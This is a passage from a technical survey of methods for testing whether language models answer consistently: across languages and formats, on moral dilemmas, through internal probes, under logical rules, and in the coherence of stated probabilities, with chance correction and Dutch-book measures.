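*Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) separates consistency from accuracy by sorting pairs of answers into both right, one right and both wrong. If a question has a single correct answer, only the pairs with two wrong answers are informative, because two right answers always agree and a right answer never agrees with a wrong one. This method works for open questions but not for true/false claims, where two wrong answers to the same claim are always identical. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) drew 20 free-form answers per fact in each language from four models and compared how often each answer came up. It too found the answers unstable across languages.

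Changing the format within one language can matter just as much. Braun's neutral version asked models to choose between two labels, and GPT-4o chose the first for 63% of the English questions. When asked yes or no about that same label, it answered yes to only 37%. Consistency in one format may also not carry over to another. *PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training models to recall 60,000 facts consistently in 12 languages. The method with the largest gains in consistency did not transfer to free-form answers, a failure that a suite using only multiple-choice questions could miss.

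### Questions of value

A question like "Should I tell a white lie?" has no answer key, so a tester can measure only whether a model's answers agree with each other, not family consistency. For *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023), Scherrer, Shi and colleagues wrote 687 clear-cut scenarios, such as whether a driver should stop for a pedestrian, and 680 ambiguous ones, such as whether to help a dying parent end their life. Each scenario offered two actions. They asked about each scenario in six forms, using three question templates with the actions in both orders, and each model answered every form several times.

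Scherrer and colleagues then computed two numbers. One is the model's average uncertainty within a single form. The other is its consistency between forms:

consistency = 1 − average of KL(answers to one form ‖ average answers over all forms)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. Two hypothetical models show why both numbers are necessary. The first chooses each action half the time in every form. It is undecided, but its consistency is 1 because the wording makes no difference. The second always picks whichever action comes first. It is certain every time, but its choice reverses with the order, so its consistency is 0 with logarithms to base 2. Averaged over all six forms, both models split evenly between the actions.

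Most of the 28 models from 2023 chose the commonsense action in the clear-cut scenarios and were uncertain in the ambiguous ones. Some were uncertain even in the clear-cut scenarios, because their answers depended on the form of the question.

Later work has moved to longer and more realistic dilemmas. van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, took 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B assign blame, then changed the posts or the instructions:

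| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Removing a sentence, or adding or altering a trivial detail | 7.5% |
| Adding a persuasive remark, such as "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing" | 10.8% |
| Retelling the story from another point of view or in a more neutral style | 24.3% |
| Asking for the explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Moving the instructions to the system message, which sets up the conversation | 22.5% |

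van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat the 7.5% as mostly noise, because three identical runs failed to agree on 8.3% of dilemmas. But three runs have more chances to disagree than a single comparison does. The matching noise floor for one edited post is probably between 3% and 6%, so trivial edits do seem to have a small effect. The persuasive remarks are not pure rewordings, since other people's opinions can count as evidence.

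The 24.3% is harder to interpret. The retold posts drop the forum's vocabulary, and the paper describes evaluation prompts tailored to each format, so the labels may have changed along with the story. The last two rows are the most worrying because the dilemma did not change. Reasoning models did little better, changing 19.4% of their verdicts in a related test.

Exclusivity tests can also be applied to moral questions. A tester can tell the same conflict from each person's side and see whether the model takes the narrator's part both times or judges the conflict independently. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) used such a test on a model trained to argue through moral questions and reward itself. After training, the model's verdicts changed less when the material was reordered. But it still sided with both narrators in 44.0% of cases, compared with 45.3% before training, and it accepted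 the user's framing slightly more often.

Denials of value questions are difficult to write. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reverses its questions in two ways, by changing "approve" to "oppose" and by recasting the whole question, and notes that neither gives a perfect logical complement. For example, a person may neither approve of an action nor oppose it. The safe rule for such pairs is again to allow at most one yes. Running both kinds of reversal shows whether a result depends on which one is used.

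### Reading the pairs from inside a model

Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can test the model on the same pairs without relying on its replies. They train a simple classifier on that activity, usually at one layer, to score whether the model represents a statement as true.

Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, add "Yes" and "No" to both a claim and its denial, which makes four texts. Their classifier needs no labels. It learns to give a statement's "Yes" and "No" versions scores that add up to 1, and to avoid scoring both near 0.5. It then scores all four texts. "Claim, Yes" should score about the same as "denial, No", and their contradiction index should be low:

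index = (claim, Yes) × (denial, Yes) + (claim, No) × (denial, No)

If "Yes" scores 0.92 for the claim and 0.14 for its denial, and "No" scores 0.08 for the claim and 0.86 for its denial, the index is 0.20. If "Yes" scores 0.85 and 0.88, and "No" scores 0.15 and 0.12, the index is 0.77.

Only the comparison between the claim and the denial counts as evidence here, because the training pushes "Yes" and "No" to add up to 1. The index is also low whenever all four scores are low, so a classifier can pass without showing consistency. The other measure, polar consistency, is best near zero, but it is also exactly zero when the classifier scores everything 0.5. Neither measure means much unless the classifier can separate the statements.

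Sadiekh and colleagues found that a classifier often couldn't separate harmful from harmless statements about social groups. They tested 16 models with up to 9 billion parameters, using pairs of such statements. The classifier reached at least 75% accuracy in 28% of the larger models' layers and 1.6% of the smaller models' layers. As a control, they replaced "not" with the meaningless "ttt", which changed both of the study's measures far more than writing the pairs differently did. The classifier was therefore responding to negation. But it may have detected offensiveness rather than belief, because the pairs contrasted harmful with harmless statements, not false with true ones.

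Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, avoided that problem by using facts about topics such as cities and chemical elements. They trained classifiers on plain statements and tested them on denials of the same facts. The classifiers beat chance on none of the six topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama 3.1 8B, and all six in Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. Although beating chance is a low bar, the trend suggests that more capable models represent truth in a way that survives negation. Classifiers that perfectly separated true from false statements in the trained Llama 3.1 8B did little better than guessing when the model's weights were random, which supports the method.

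Internal readings are most useful for explaining a failure that the questions have already revealed. Ahmad and colleagues found that Llama-3B's verdicts on claims in Arabic scored 0.52, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A classifier trained on the model's internal activity scored 0.87 on the same claims, so the activity contained information that the verdicts did not reflect. When they adjusted the Arabic activity to line up with the English, the verdicts rose to 0.84. Yoon and colleagues found a direction in the activity of Gemma 3 12B that carries the effect of "not", and removing it restored the original answer in up to 49% of cases. Interventions like these are stronger evidence than a classifier's score because they show that the model's answers depend on the activity that was changed.

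A fixed suite can't easily use these methods as standard scores. They require access to a model's internals, which outside testers don't have for closed models such as GPT-5.6 Luna or Claude Sonnet 5. The tester must also train a new classifier and choose a layer for each model, so a difference between two models' scores may come from the classifiers. A model whose internal activity is consistent can also still give users contradictory answers.

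## Testing whether answers obey logical rules

A logic test checks whether a model that accepts some statements also accepts what follows from them. This report has already covered the simplest logical rule, that a claim and its exact denial get opposite answers, and the table adds six more. The last column lists the answers that break each rule, in the order of the questions.

| Rule | Questions | Answers that break it |
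|---|---|---|
| Implication | Is a whale a mammal? Is a whale an animal? | yes, no |
| Contraposition | If something is a whale, must it be a mammal? If something is not a mammal, must it be something other than a whale? | yes, no; no, yes |
| Transitivity | Is the Louvre in Paris? Is Paris in France? Is the Louvre in France? | yes, yes, no |
| Symmetry | Does Spain border Portugal? Does Portugal border Spain? | yes, no; no, yes |
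| Conjunction | Is gold a metal? Is helium a gas? Is it true both that gold is a metal and that helium is a gas? | yes, yes, no; or a yes to the third after any no |
| Disjunction | Is gold a metal? Is helium a metal? Is at least one of gold and helium a metal? | no, no, yes; or a no to the third after any yes |

An implication runs one way only, so a no to its first question leaves the second open.

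GPT-5.4-mini failed more often on contraposition than on any other change in Gu and Chen's tests. A conditional and its contrapositive are equivalent only if the conditional is strict. "If it rains, the match will probably be cancelled" does not imply "if the match goes ahead, it probably isn't raining". Suppose it rains on nine match days in ten, rain cancels 60% of the matches on those days, and every match on a dry day goes ahead. Then 78% of the matches that go ahead are played in the rain.

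Transitivity tests only work for transitive relations. "Borders" isn't one, since Portugal borders Spain and Spain borders France, but Portugal doesn't border France. An ordering such as "born before" rules out a second pattern of answers, "no, no, yes". If Mozart was not born before Beethoven, and Beethoven was not born before Chopin, then Mozart can't have been born before Chopin. The Louvre questions allow that pattern, because the Louvre could be in Lyon, and so in France, even if Paris were in another country.

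If one statement contradicts another, the second also contradicts the first, but language models sometimes break this symmetry rule. In *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025), models judged pairs of mathematical statements. In about one in ten contradictory pairs, they judged that the first statement contradicted the second but not that the second contradicted the first. *Aligning with Logic* (2024) applies a related rule to models that compare two items, such as two answers to a user's question. The model's preference should not depend on which item comes first.

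For disjunctions, "at least one of" is a safer wording than "or", which in everyday English often means one but not both.

### How much a pass tells you

Suppose a model ignores the questions and flips a coin for every answer. Two yes/no questions have four possible patterns of answers, and only one of them breaks an implication, so the model passes 3 times in 4. It passes the Louvre test 7 times in 8. But it passes an either-or rule, such as the one for a claim and its denial, only half the time. Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, use this chance rate to define how informative a rule is, in bits:

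informativeness = −log₂(chance rate)

They also correct scores for chance, so that 0 is what coin flips would earn and 1 is perfect:

corrected score = (score − chance rate) / (1 − chance rate)

A 90% pass rate gives (0.90 − 0.75) / 0.25 = 0.6 on an implication test and (0.90 − 0.875) / 0.125 = 0.2 on a transitivity test.

| Rule | Patterns allowed | Chance rate | Informativeness | A 90% pass rate, corrected |
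|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity, as in the Louvre questions | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 0.193 bits | 0.2 |
| Transitivity of an ordering | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 0.415 bits | 0.6 |
| Implication | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.415 bits | 0.6 |
| Either-or, contraposition, symmetry | 2 of 4 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.8 |
| Conjunction, disjunction | 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.8 |

A model that answers by coin flip passes five separate Louvre-type tests in a row about half the time, since (7/8)⁵ ≈ 0.51. Five such passes are therefore about as strong evidence of consistency as one pass on a claim and its denial.

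Corrected scores can also be negative, and the minimum depends on the rule. A model that fails every test scores −1 on an either-or rule, −3 on implication and −7 on transitivity. Averaging corrected scores across rules therefore gives the most weight to failures on the least informative rules, which testers rarely want. Reporting each rule separately avoids this problem.

The correction assumes that a model guesses yes or no with equal probability, but real models tend to favor one answer. A model that answers yes to a random 90% of questions breaks an implication only when it answers yes to the premise and no to the conclusion, which happens 9% of the time. Its 91% pass rate becomes a respectable 0.64 after correction, even though its answers don't depend on the questions. The same model would pass only 18% of tests that pair a claim with its denial, so a suite that tests implications should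 also test denials of the same statements.

It also helps to count only the families in which the model accepts the premise. A model that answers at random then passes an implication half the time instead of three-quarters of the time. This also excludes families in which the model answers no to everything. *Reasoning about concepts with LLMs* (2024) tested models with clusters of related questions whose answers should all be yes. A model that says no to a whole cluster may lack the knowledge, whereas one that says yes to all but one question has contradicted itself.

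Some logic tests instead give the model premises and ask whether a conclusion follows. A single question like this can't reveal an inconsistency, but a tester can also ask whether the conclusion fails to follow, which makes an either-or pair. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) does this, beginning one question with "Is it true that" and the other with "Is it false that" so that the wording favours neither answer.

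### Compound claims

*Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (Ghosh, Hasan and colleagues, 2024; ICLR 2025) tests whether models' judgments of compound claims are consistent with their judgments of the parts. The claims use "and", "or" and "not" to combine facts from knowledge graphs, which are databases that store facts as links between things. For example, a model that accepts one fact and rejects another must, to be consistent, reject the claim that both are true.

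GPT-4o's consistency was 0.91 for negation and 0.95 for facts joined by a single "and" or "or". It fell to between 0.81 and 0.87 for facts with two operators, and to 0.64 for syllogisms. The scoring does not explain the drop from one operator to two. The chance rate is one half however many parts a compound claim has, because the answers to the parts determine the answer to the whole. Corrected for chance, GPT-4o's scores are 0.90 with one operator and 0.62 to 0.74 with two.

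Two other results show why consistency scores should be reported alongside accuracy scores. In one test without supporting facts in the prompt, accuracy was 0.51 and consistency only 0.03, as would happen if the model gave a true claim and its false counterpart the same answer almost every time. In a test of De Morgan's laws, consistency was 1.00 but accuracy was 0.25, because the model called everything true, which passes the consistency check trivially. Correcting for chance does not reveal this problem, since a score of 1 stays at 1.

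A weakness of the negation test is that its score partly measures knowledge. Ghosh and colleagues "negated" each fact by swapping in a false name, so "Paris is the capital of Italy" would serve as the negation of "Paris is the capital of France". These claims can't both be true, but they can both be false. A model can therefore reject both without contradicting itself, yet the test counts this as inconsistent.

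### Checking a whole ordering

Testing three objects at a time finds few contradictions, because most patterns of answers are logically consistent. In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) checked whole sets of objects at once. For 20 artworks, they asked 380 questions, covering every pair in both orders: whether A came out before or after B, and whether B came out before or after A.

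For each answer, they drew an arrow from the work the model called earlier to the one it called later. If the answers are consistent, the works can be lined up so that every arrow points forward. A loop, such as A before B, B before C and C before A, makes this impossible. The inconsistency score is the number of arrows that point backward in the best line-up the program can find, divided by the number of pairs, which is 190 for 20 works. A model that always answered "before" would score 100%.

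Lin and colleagues tested 12 models in this way, on dates and on places in the United States. The table gives the inconsistency scores of five of them, in percent:

| Model | Artworks | Older historical figures | Recent historical figures | US cities, east–west | US cities, north–south |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.7 | 9.5 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o | 4.2 | 13.7 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
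| o4-mini | 14.7 | 14.7 | 3.7 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.9 | 25.9 | 27.0 | 82.2 | 25.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 21.2 | 57.1 | 63.0 | 74.8 | 75.1 |

The score is the number of answers that conflict with the best ordering, divided by the number of pairs. Each pair has two answers, so o4-mini's 14.7% on artworks means that 28 of its 380 answers, or about 7%, conflicted with that ordering. The best ordering is too hard to compute exactly for large sets, so the published scores are upper limits. A second method, which places the objects along a line to fit the answers as closely as possible, gave very similar results, with a correlation of 0.98.

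Lin and colleagues traced the contradictions to several causes. Models sometimes gave the same event different dates in different answers. Some favored one answer, such as "before", and some worked out the relation correctly but reported it the wrong way round. Many also made mistakes when comparing negative longitudes, which explains why Llama-3-8B did so much worse from east to west than from north to south. A model that reversed every longitude would have described a mirror image of the country without contradicting itself, and so scored 0%. The models must therefore have made these mistakes only occasionally.

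The paper also uses the word "inconsistency" for tests in which the prompt contains enough information to settle every answer, so the score is the error rate. One such test gave the models ten family relations among 11 people and required them to infer the rest by combining rules such as "the father of a father is a grandfather". The error rate was 2.0% for o4-mini, 9.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and 13.7% for GPT-4o. DeepSeek-R1 labelled the same person both a great-grandfather and a grandmother. Qwen3-235B got only 8.8% wrong, so its very poor scores on cities may be partly due to the prompt or to how the program parsed its answers.

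Another test of this kind described a fictional map as a chain, giving each object's position relative to the next. GPT-4o got 73% of the east–west relations wrong, which is worse than guessing. The wording may explain this, because "Object 0 to Object 1 is east" could mean that either object is farther east. A model that consistently misread it would have a very high error rate without contradicting itself.

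Spotting a contradiction is a different skill from avoiding one. In a test where every prompt contained contradictory positions and an invitation to point this out, o4-mini did so in 99% of cases, DeepSeek-R1 in 58% and GPT-4o in 15%. Because every prompt was contradictory, a model that always reported a contradiction would have scored 100%.

Lin and colleagues also trained two models on the dates and coordinates behind the questions. Llama-3-8B's accuracy on the positions of US states rose from 27% to 96%, but its inconsistency when comparing states barely changed. Qwen2-7B learned less, and its inconsistency rose on all five sets, by 9 to 23 points. These were small models from 2024, but the result is a good reason to test relations between facts as well as the facts themselves.

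### Rules that feed into other rules

Newer models do very well on single conditional rules. *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT 5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on a procedure that medical reviewers use to judge whether a clinical trial's result is biased. The reviewer answers 22 questions in five areas, and some questions apply only after certain earlier answers. Fixed rules then turn the answers into a rating for each area, and the overall rating generally matches the worst of the five.

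This structure lets a tester check whether a model's answers are consistent with each other at each level. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly identified whether a conditional question applied 98.9% of the time. Its rating for an area matched the one implied by its own answers 87.6% of the time, and its overall rating followed from its area ratings 99.6% of the time. But only 45.1% of its assessments were consistent throughout.

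Huang and colleagues call this a catastrophic compounding of errors. Most of it is ordinary multiplication. Gemini's consistency in the five areas and at the final step gives:

0.951 × 0.585 × 0.879 × 0.975 × 0.991 × 0.996 ≈ 0.47

Most of the inconsistency comes from one area, departures from the treatment that the trial intended, where no model was consistent more than 71.7% of the time. If Gemini had been as consistent there as in its next weakest area, the product would be 0.71.

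### Reading the rules from next-word probabilities

The tests described so far all use a model's written answers. ModelLog, a framework by Richardson and colleagues, uses the probabilities that a model gives to possible next words, so it can test base models, which have been trained to predict text but not further trained to answer questions. The researchers used it to build a suite called ProbCT and tested 12 base models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters.

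For example, the text "A golden retriever is a ..." can continue with "dog" or "mammal". A model that supports "dog" should also support "mammal". Raw probabilities are a poor guide to support because they must sum to 1 across all the words that could come next. ModelLog therefore multiplies the odds of each word by an estimate of the number of plausible continuations. With about 50 plausible continuations, a word with a raw probability of 2% gets a support of about 0.5.

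If a is the support for the premise and b the support for the conclusion, the implication holds with a probability of:

1 − a(1 − b)

ModelLog then compares this with the chance rate of 0.75. The main score is the share of examples on which a model beats chance, so it is not a pass rate. On an either-or rule, a model beats chance only when one statement has support above 0.5 and the other has support below 0.5.

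ProbCT has five types of rule, with examples drawn from a dictionary-like database and a general knowledge base. The table gives the scores, in percent, of the smallest and largest models in each of the three model families:

| Model | Transitivity | Implication | Negation | Exclusive categories | Exclusive places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270M | 81.0 | 79.7 | 18.5 | 48.7 | 18.5 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 40.4 | 45.2 | 19.2 | 54.7 | 23.8 |
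| Llama 3.2, 1B | 52.7 | 68.7 | 23.1 | 64.0 | 31.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 35.2 | 50.0 | 22.7 | 60.0 | 16.1 |
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 76.4 | 82.8 | 17.2 | 58.2 | 9.1 |
| Qwen3, 14B | 56.4 | 64.1 | 20.9 | 65.9 | 12.6 |

The low scores on negation are the most reliable results. No model beat chance on more than about 23% of examples, and the scores stayed low when Richardson and colleagues estimated the number of plausible continuations in two other ways. The scores for exclusive places are less reliable. Gemma 3 12B's score rose from 23.8% to 44.4% under one alternative estimate and to 59.4% under the other. The rule for exclusive places also requires a model to support exactly one of two places, such as France and Germany for Paris. Like the negation test by Ghosh and colleagues, it therefore penalises a model that supports neither.

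The surprising result is that larger models did worse on implication and transitivity. Richardson and colleagues explain it by where the models put their probability. Given the text "Ctenocephalides felis is a type of ...", which names the cat flea, the two Gemma models responded like this:

| Model | Support for "flea" | Support for "insect" | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270M | 0.07 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
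| Gemma 3, 12B | 0.83 | 0.03 | −2.21 |

The larger model evidently identifies the animal correctly, but it fails because it puts its probability on the specific word, which a knowledgeable writer would also choose, and leaves little for the broader one. The smaller model passes mainly because it doesn't support the premise. Richardson and colleagues warn against concluding that larger models are worse reasoners. Their warning is right and, if anything, too mild, because a low probability for "insect" as the next word is weak evidence that a model would reject the statement that a flea is an insect.

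A second version of the test supports this explanation. It requires a model to support all the true statements in an example, so ignoring the premise no longer helps. In this version, the decline with size largely disappears for Gemma and Qwen. On implication, the smallest Gemma model scores 39.5% and the largest 40.7%. Llama's scores still fall with size, from 60.8% to 43.9%, so the explanation may not apply to every model family.

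## Testing whether stated probabilities fit together

Probabilities allow finer tests than yes/no answers because they show how large a contradiction is and can reveal contradictions that yes/no answers miss. Suppose a model gives a 95% chance that a match will go ahead and a 40% chance that it won't. Converted to yes/no answers, these are a consistent yes and no, but the probabilities add up to 1.35 instead of 1. A model that gives 51% to both statements would answer yes to each, which looks like a complete contradiction, but its probabilities add up to 1.02, only 0.02 too high.

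These are the main rules that coherent probabilities must obey, each with an example that breaks it:

| Rule | Condition | Probabilities that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and denial | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | Rain 0.7, no rain 0.4 |
| Exclusive options that cover every case | The probabilities add up to 1 | Win 0.5, draw 0.3, loss 0.3 |
| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | Wins the final 0.4, reaches the final 0.3 |
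| Product rule | P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) | Reaches the final 0.5, wins it if they reach it 0.6, reaches and wins it 0.4 |
| "And" | P(A) + P(B) − 1 ≤ P(A and B) ≤ the smaller of P(A) and P(B) | Rain on Saturday 0.8, on Sunday 0.7, on both days 0.4 |
| "And" with "or" | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | Saturday 0.5, Sunday 0.4, either 0.6, both 0.2 |

Paleka and colleagues tested ten rules of this kind, including all of these except the second. They also adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to fit one or two rules at a time. This reduced violations of those rules but did not reliably reduce violations of the others, which is a good reason for a suite to cover several rules.

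A model's probabilities may satisfy every rule checked one at a time and still be incoherent, so finding some errors requires testing all the probabilities together. Suppose a model gives each of three runners a 50% chance of winning a race, and a 0% chance that any two of them both win. Each pair passes the "and" rule, which requires the chance that both win to be at least 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0. But if no two runners can both win, their chances can add up to at most 1, and these add up to 1.5.

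### Measuring incoherence with bets

Bruno de Finetti's 1937 coherence theorem provides a test of whether probabilities fit together. It treats each probability as the price of a bet. If the probability of rain is 0.6, a ticket that pays $1 if it rains costs $0.60. The theorem states that a set of probabilities is coherent if and only if no combination of bets at those prices guarantees a profit. A combination that does is called a Dutch book.

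In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) recommends the theorem for testing language models because it covers every implication of the probability rules for the questions asked. A model that passes can't fail any other coherence test of the same answers. Andrews also advises giving the model one role, such as a weather forecaster, for all the questions in a set, since it isn't clear that answers given in different roles should agree.

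The size of the best Dutch book measures how incoherent the answers are:

profit = max over b of [ min over outcomes of Σ bᵢ(Eᵢ − pᵢ) ], where Σ|bᵢ| ≤ 1

Here pᵢ is the stated probability of event i, and Eᵢ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The stake bᵢ is negative for a bet against the event. Capping the total stake at 1 keeps the profit finite. Linear programming, a standard method, finds the best bets.

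*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example from forecasts of a stock's return. A model gave a probability of 0.4000 that the return would be slightly negative, 0.3833 that it would be slightly positive, and 0.8167 that it would fall in one of those two ranges. The first two probabilities add up to only 0.7833, so a bettor can buy a third of a ticket on each range, for about 0.2611 in total, and sell a third of a ticket on the combined range for about 0.2722. If the return falls in either range, the winning ticket pays exactly what the bettor owes on the combined range. If it falls outside both, no ticket pays. Either way, the bettor keeps 0.0111 per unit staked.

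This profit also equals the smallest adjustment that makes the answers coherent, where the size of an adjustment is the largest change to any single probability. In the example, raising both parts by 0.0111 and lowering the whole by 0.0111 makes the answers coherent. Adding questions can raise the profit but never lower it, so scores are comparable only between models that answered the same set.

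Paleka and colleagues use a different kind of betting, in which prices move as the bettor trades. A bettor who moves a price from a to b earns ln(b/a) if the event happens and ln((1 − b)/(1 − a)) if it doesn't, and either amount can be a loss. The measure is the largest profit the bettor can guarantee. For a claim with probability p and a denial with probability q, it is:

V = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

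If p is 0.5 and q is 0.6, the bettor does best by moving the claim's probability to about 0.449 and the denial's to about 0.551. If the claim is true, the bettor loses 0.106 on the first trade and gains 0.117 on the second. If it is false, the bettor gains 0.096 on the first and loses 0.086 on the second. The profit is about 0.01 in both cases.

The two measures can disagree about which error is worse:

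| Claim | Denial | Distance of the sum from 1 | Dutch-book profit | Paleka and colleagues' measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.0001 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.057 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.174 |

Paleka and colleagues' measure scores the third row as far worse than the second, because giving 1% to something that should have 11% is a large relative error. This makes the measure suitable for forecasts of rare events. But it is infinite for a model that gives a probability of 1 to both a claim and its denial, so a tester has to decide in advance how to treat answers of exactly 0 or 1.

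Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed when the measure reaches 0.01, the level in the second row. By that standard, OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed 58% of claim-and-denial pairs built from questions on forecasting sites, 56% of paraphrase pairs and 27% of consequence pairs. The last rate is lower at least partly because, as with yes/no answers, there are fewer ways to break the consequence rule.

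### Fifteen models and the stock market

Andrews and Sarkar applied the Dutch-book measure to 15 models in a study published in September 2026. They gave each model a stock's last 60 daily returns and asked for probabilities about the next day's return, which they divided into four ranges. The four ranges combine into 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain. They asked each question in a separate session, as if from a different user. The study covers 100 combinations of stock and date from late 2025 and 365,100 answers, about 95% of them from GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI.

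GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent, with an average profit of 0.002 per unit staked. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, at 0.199. On average, its probabilities were as incoherent as giving a 70% chance to both a claim and its denial. Rounding could produce a profit of at most 0.00005, so it doesn't explain even the 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B.

Coherence separated the models much better than accuracy did. Of the 105 possible pairs of the 15 models, 101 showed a statistically clear difference in coherence, but only 32 did in forecast accuracy. The two rankings were similar, with a correlation of 0.91. Better separation is useful for comparing models on a small budget, though the subject probably exaggerates the advantage. Next-day stock returns are very hard to predict, so good and bad forecasters get similar accuracy scores, and luck decides much of the difference. Coherence doesn't depend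 on how the stocks performed. On a more predictable subject, accuracy might separate more of the pairs.

Andrews and Sarkar also asked for forecasts of a single day's return two, five and ten years ahead, and found average profits of 0.007 to 0.008.

Questions that link events were harder to answer consistently. Adding questions about two stocks together, such as whether both would fall sharply, raised the profit by about 0.0024. Some increase was expected, since extra questions can never lower the measure. Andrews and Sarkar therefore also compared question sets of equal size, and those with tighter logical links still produced more incoherence.

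### What else is in the prompt

Andrews and Sarkar then retested GPT-OSS-120B, which had been very coherent in the main test. This time they added a short note from the person asking to the prompt, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way." Most of the seven notes made the answers significantly less coherent, and the worst increased the profit roughly tenfold. The two most harmful were a guess from someone who admitted to knowing little about forecasting ("my gut says the probability is around 70%") and a remark about feeling optimistic. A note about a phone battery at 70% also had an effect.

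Some of these notes might be weak evidence about the stock. But evidence that makes a rise more likely should make a fall less likely by the same amount. A model that drifts towards 70% on every question will give a rise and a fall probabilities that add up to more than 100%. A fixed suite therefore has to keep the whole prompt the same, including the parts that seem harmless.

Useful information could also reduce coherence. Telling the model how often recent returns had fallen into each range improved coherence, but instructing it to count the returns itself made coherence much worse, and so did a news headline about the company. Averaging over repeated runs helped only a little, because 95% of the answers were the same in all five runs.

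The most effective change was to ask GPT-OSS-120B all 14 questions in one prompt, which left hardly any incoherence beyond rounding. The model can evidently produce probabilities that fit together when the questions appear together. A suite that asks related questions in one prompt therefore tests whether a model can make its answers fit. Asking them separately tests whether the answers fit without that help, which is usually closer to real use because most users ask one question at a time.

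### GPT-5 and human judges

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that models of that time broke the rules of probability systematically, in ways that resembled human errors. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, found a different pattern in GPT-5. They used an earlier survey in which 553 Americans each made 78 judgments about the 2020 presidential election, such as the chance that Joe Biden would win Ohio, or both Ohio and Michigan. In November 2025 they put the same questions to GPT-5 in 553 sessions, each time telling it to answer as a person with one participant's age, gender, education and home state.

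| Test | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Biden wins a state + Trump wins it: average distance from 1 | 0.248 | 0.00004 |
| The four possible results in two states: average distance of the sum from 1 | 1.250 | 0.001 |
| "Both" judged likelier than one of its parts | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| "Either" judged less likely than one of its parts | 57.5% | 18.7% |

GPT-5 was almost perfect on the first two rules but broke the other two in nearly a fifth of cases. It would have appeared coherent on a suite that tested only claims and denials. But the last two rows count violations of any size, and GPT-5's were mostly small.

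The procedure may partly explain the near-perfect sums. GPT-5 had access to its seven most recent answers, and each session began with the six questions about single states. When it gave Trump's chances in Ohio, any earlier answer about Biden's chances there was still available, so it could subtract that answer from 100. By the time most of the "both" and "either" questions came, those six answers were no longer available. Imannezhad and colleagues expected the memory limit to have only a minor effect and did not test other limits, but the stock market results suggest it could matter a lot.

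They also found that sessions with more errors on "both" had more errors on "either", with a correlation of 0.97, compared with 0.03 for people. They interpret this as a sign of a single mechanism and compare it to a model of judgment based on quantum probability. Arithmetic alone may explain the correlation. If only Biden or Trump can win, "Biden wins Ohio or Michigan" is the denial of "Trump wins both". If GPT-5's probabilities for these two add up to 1, as they did for other statements and their denials, then judging "Biden wins Ohio or Michigan" less likely than "Biden wins Ohio" is the same error as judging "Trump wins both" more likely than "Trump wins Ohio", so the errors would come in matching pairs.

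GPT-5's training data presumably included the result of the 2020 election, which could have explained its low error rates. To check, Imannezhad and colleagues repeated 100 of the sessions with the 2028 election and unnamed candidates. The rates fell further, to 12.9% and 14.7%.

### Ten questions about each item

Li and colleagues' September 2026 comparison of Jev and Qwen3.8-27B is a good example to follow when building a probability test, because it checks several other explanations for its main result. It uses 160 items, each with three labels of which exactly one applies. In 100 items, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the other 60, it is to decide which answer to a medical research question a text supports.

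Each item has ten questions. For each of the three labels, three questions ask the model for the probability that the label applies, that it does not apply, and that one of the other two applies. The tenth question asks which label applies. Every question repeats the definitions and states that exactly one label applies, so the rules the probabilities should satisfy follow from the text.

The main measure is how far the probabilities of "the label is X" and "the label is not X" are from adding up to 1. The average distance was 0.064 for Jev. For Qwen, it was 0.293 when calculated from the probability of the first word of its reply, and 0.122 when calculated from the probability it wrote out.

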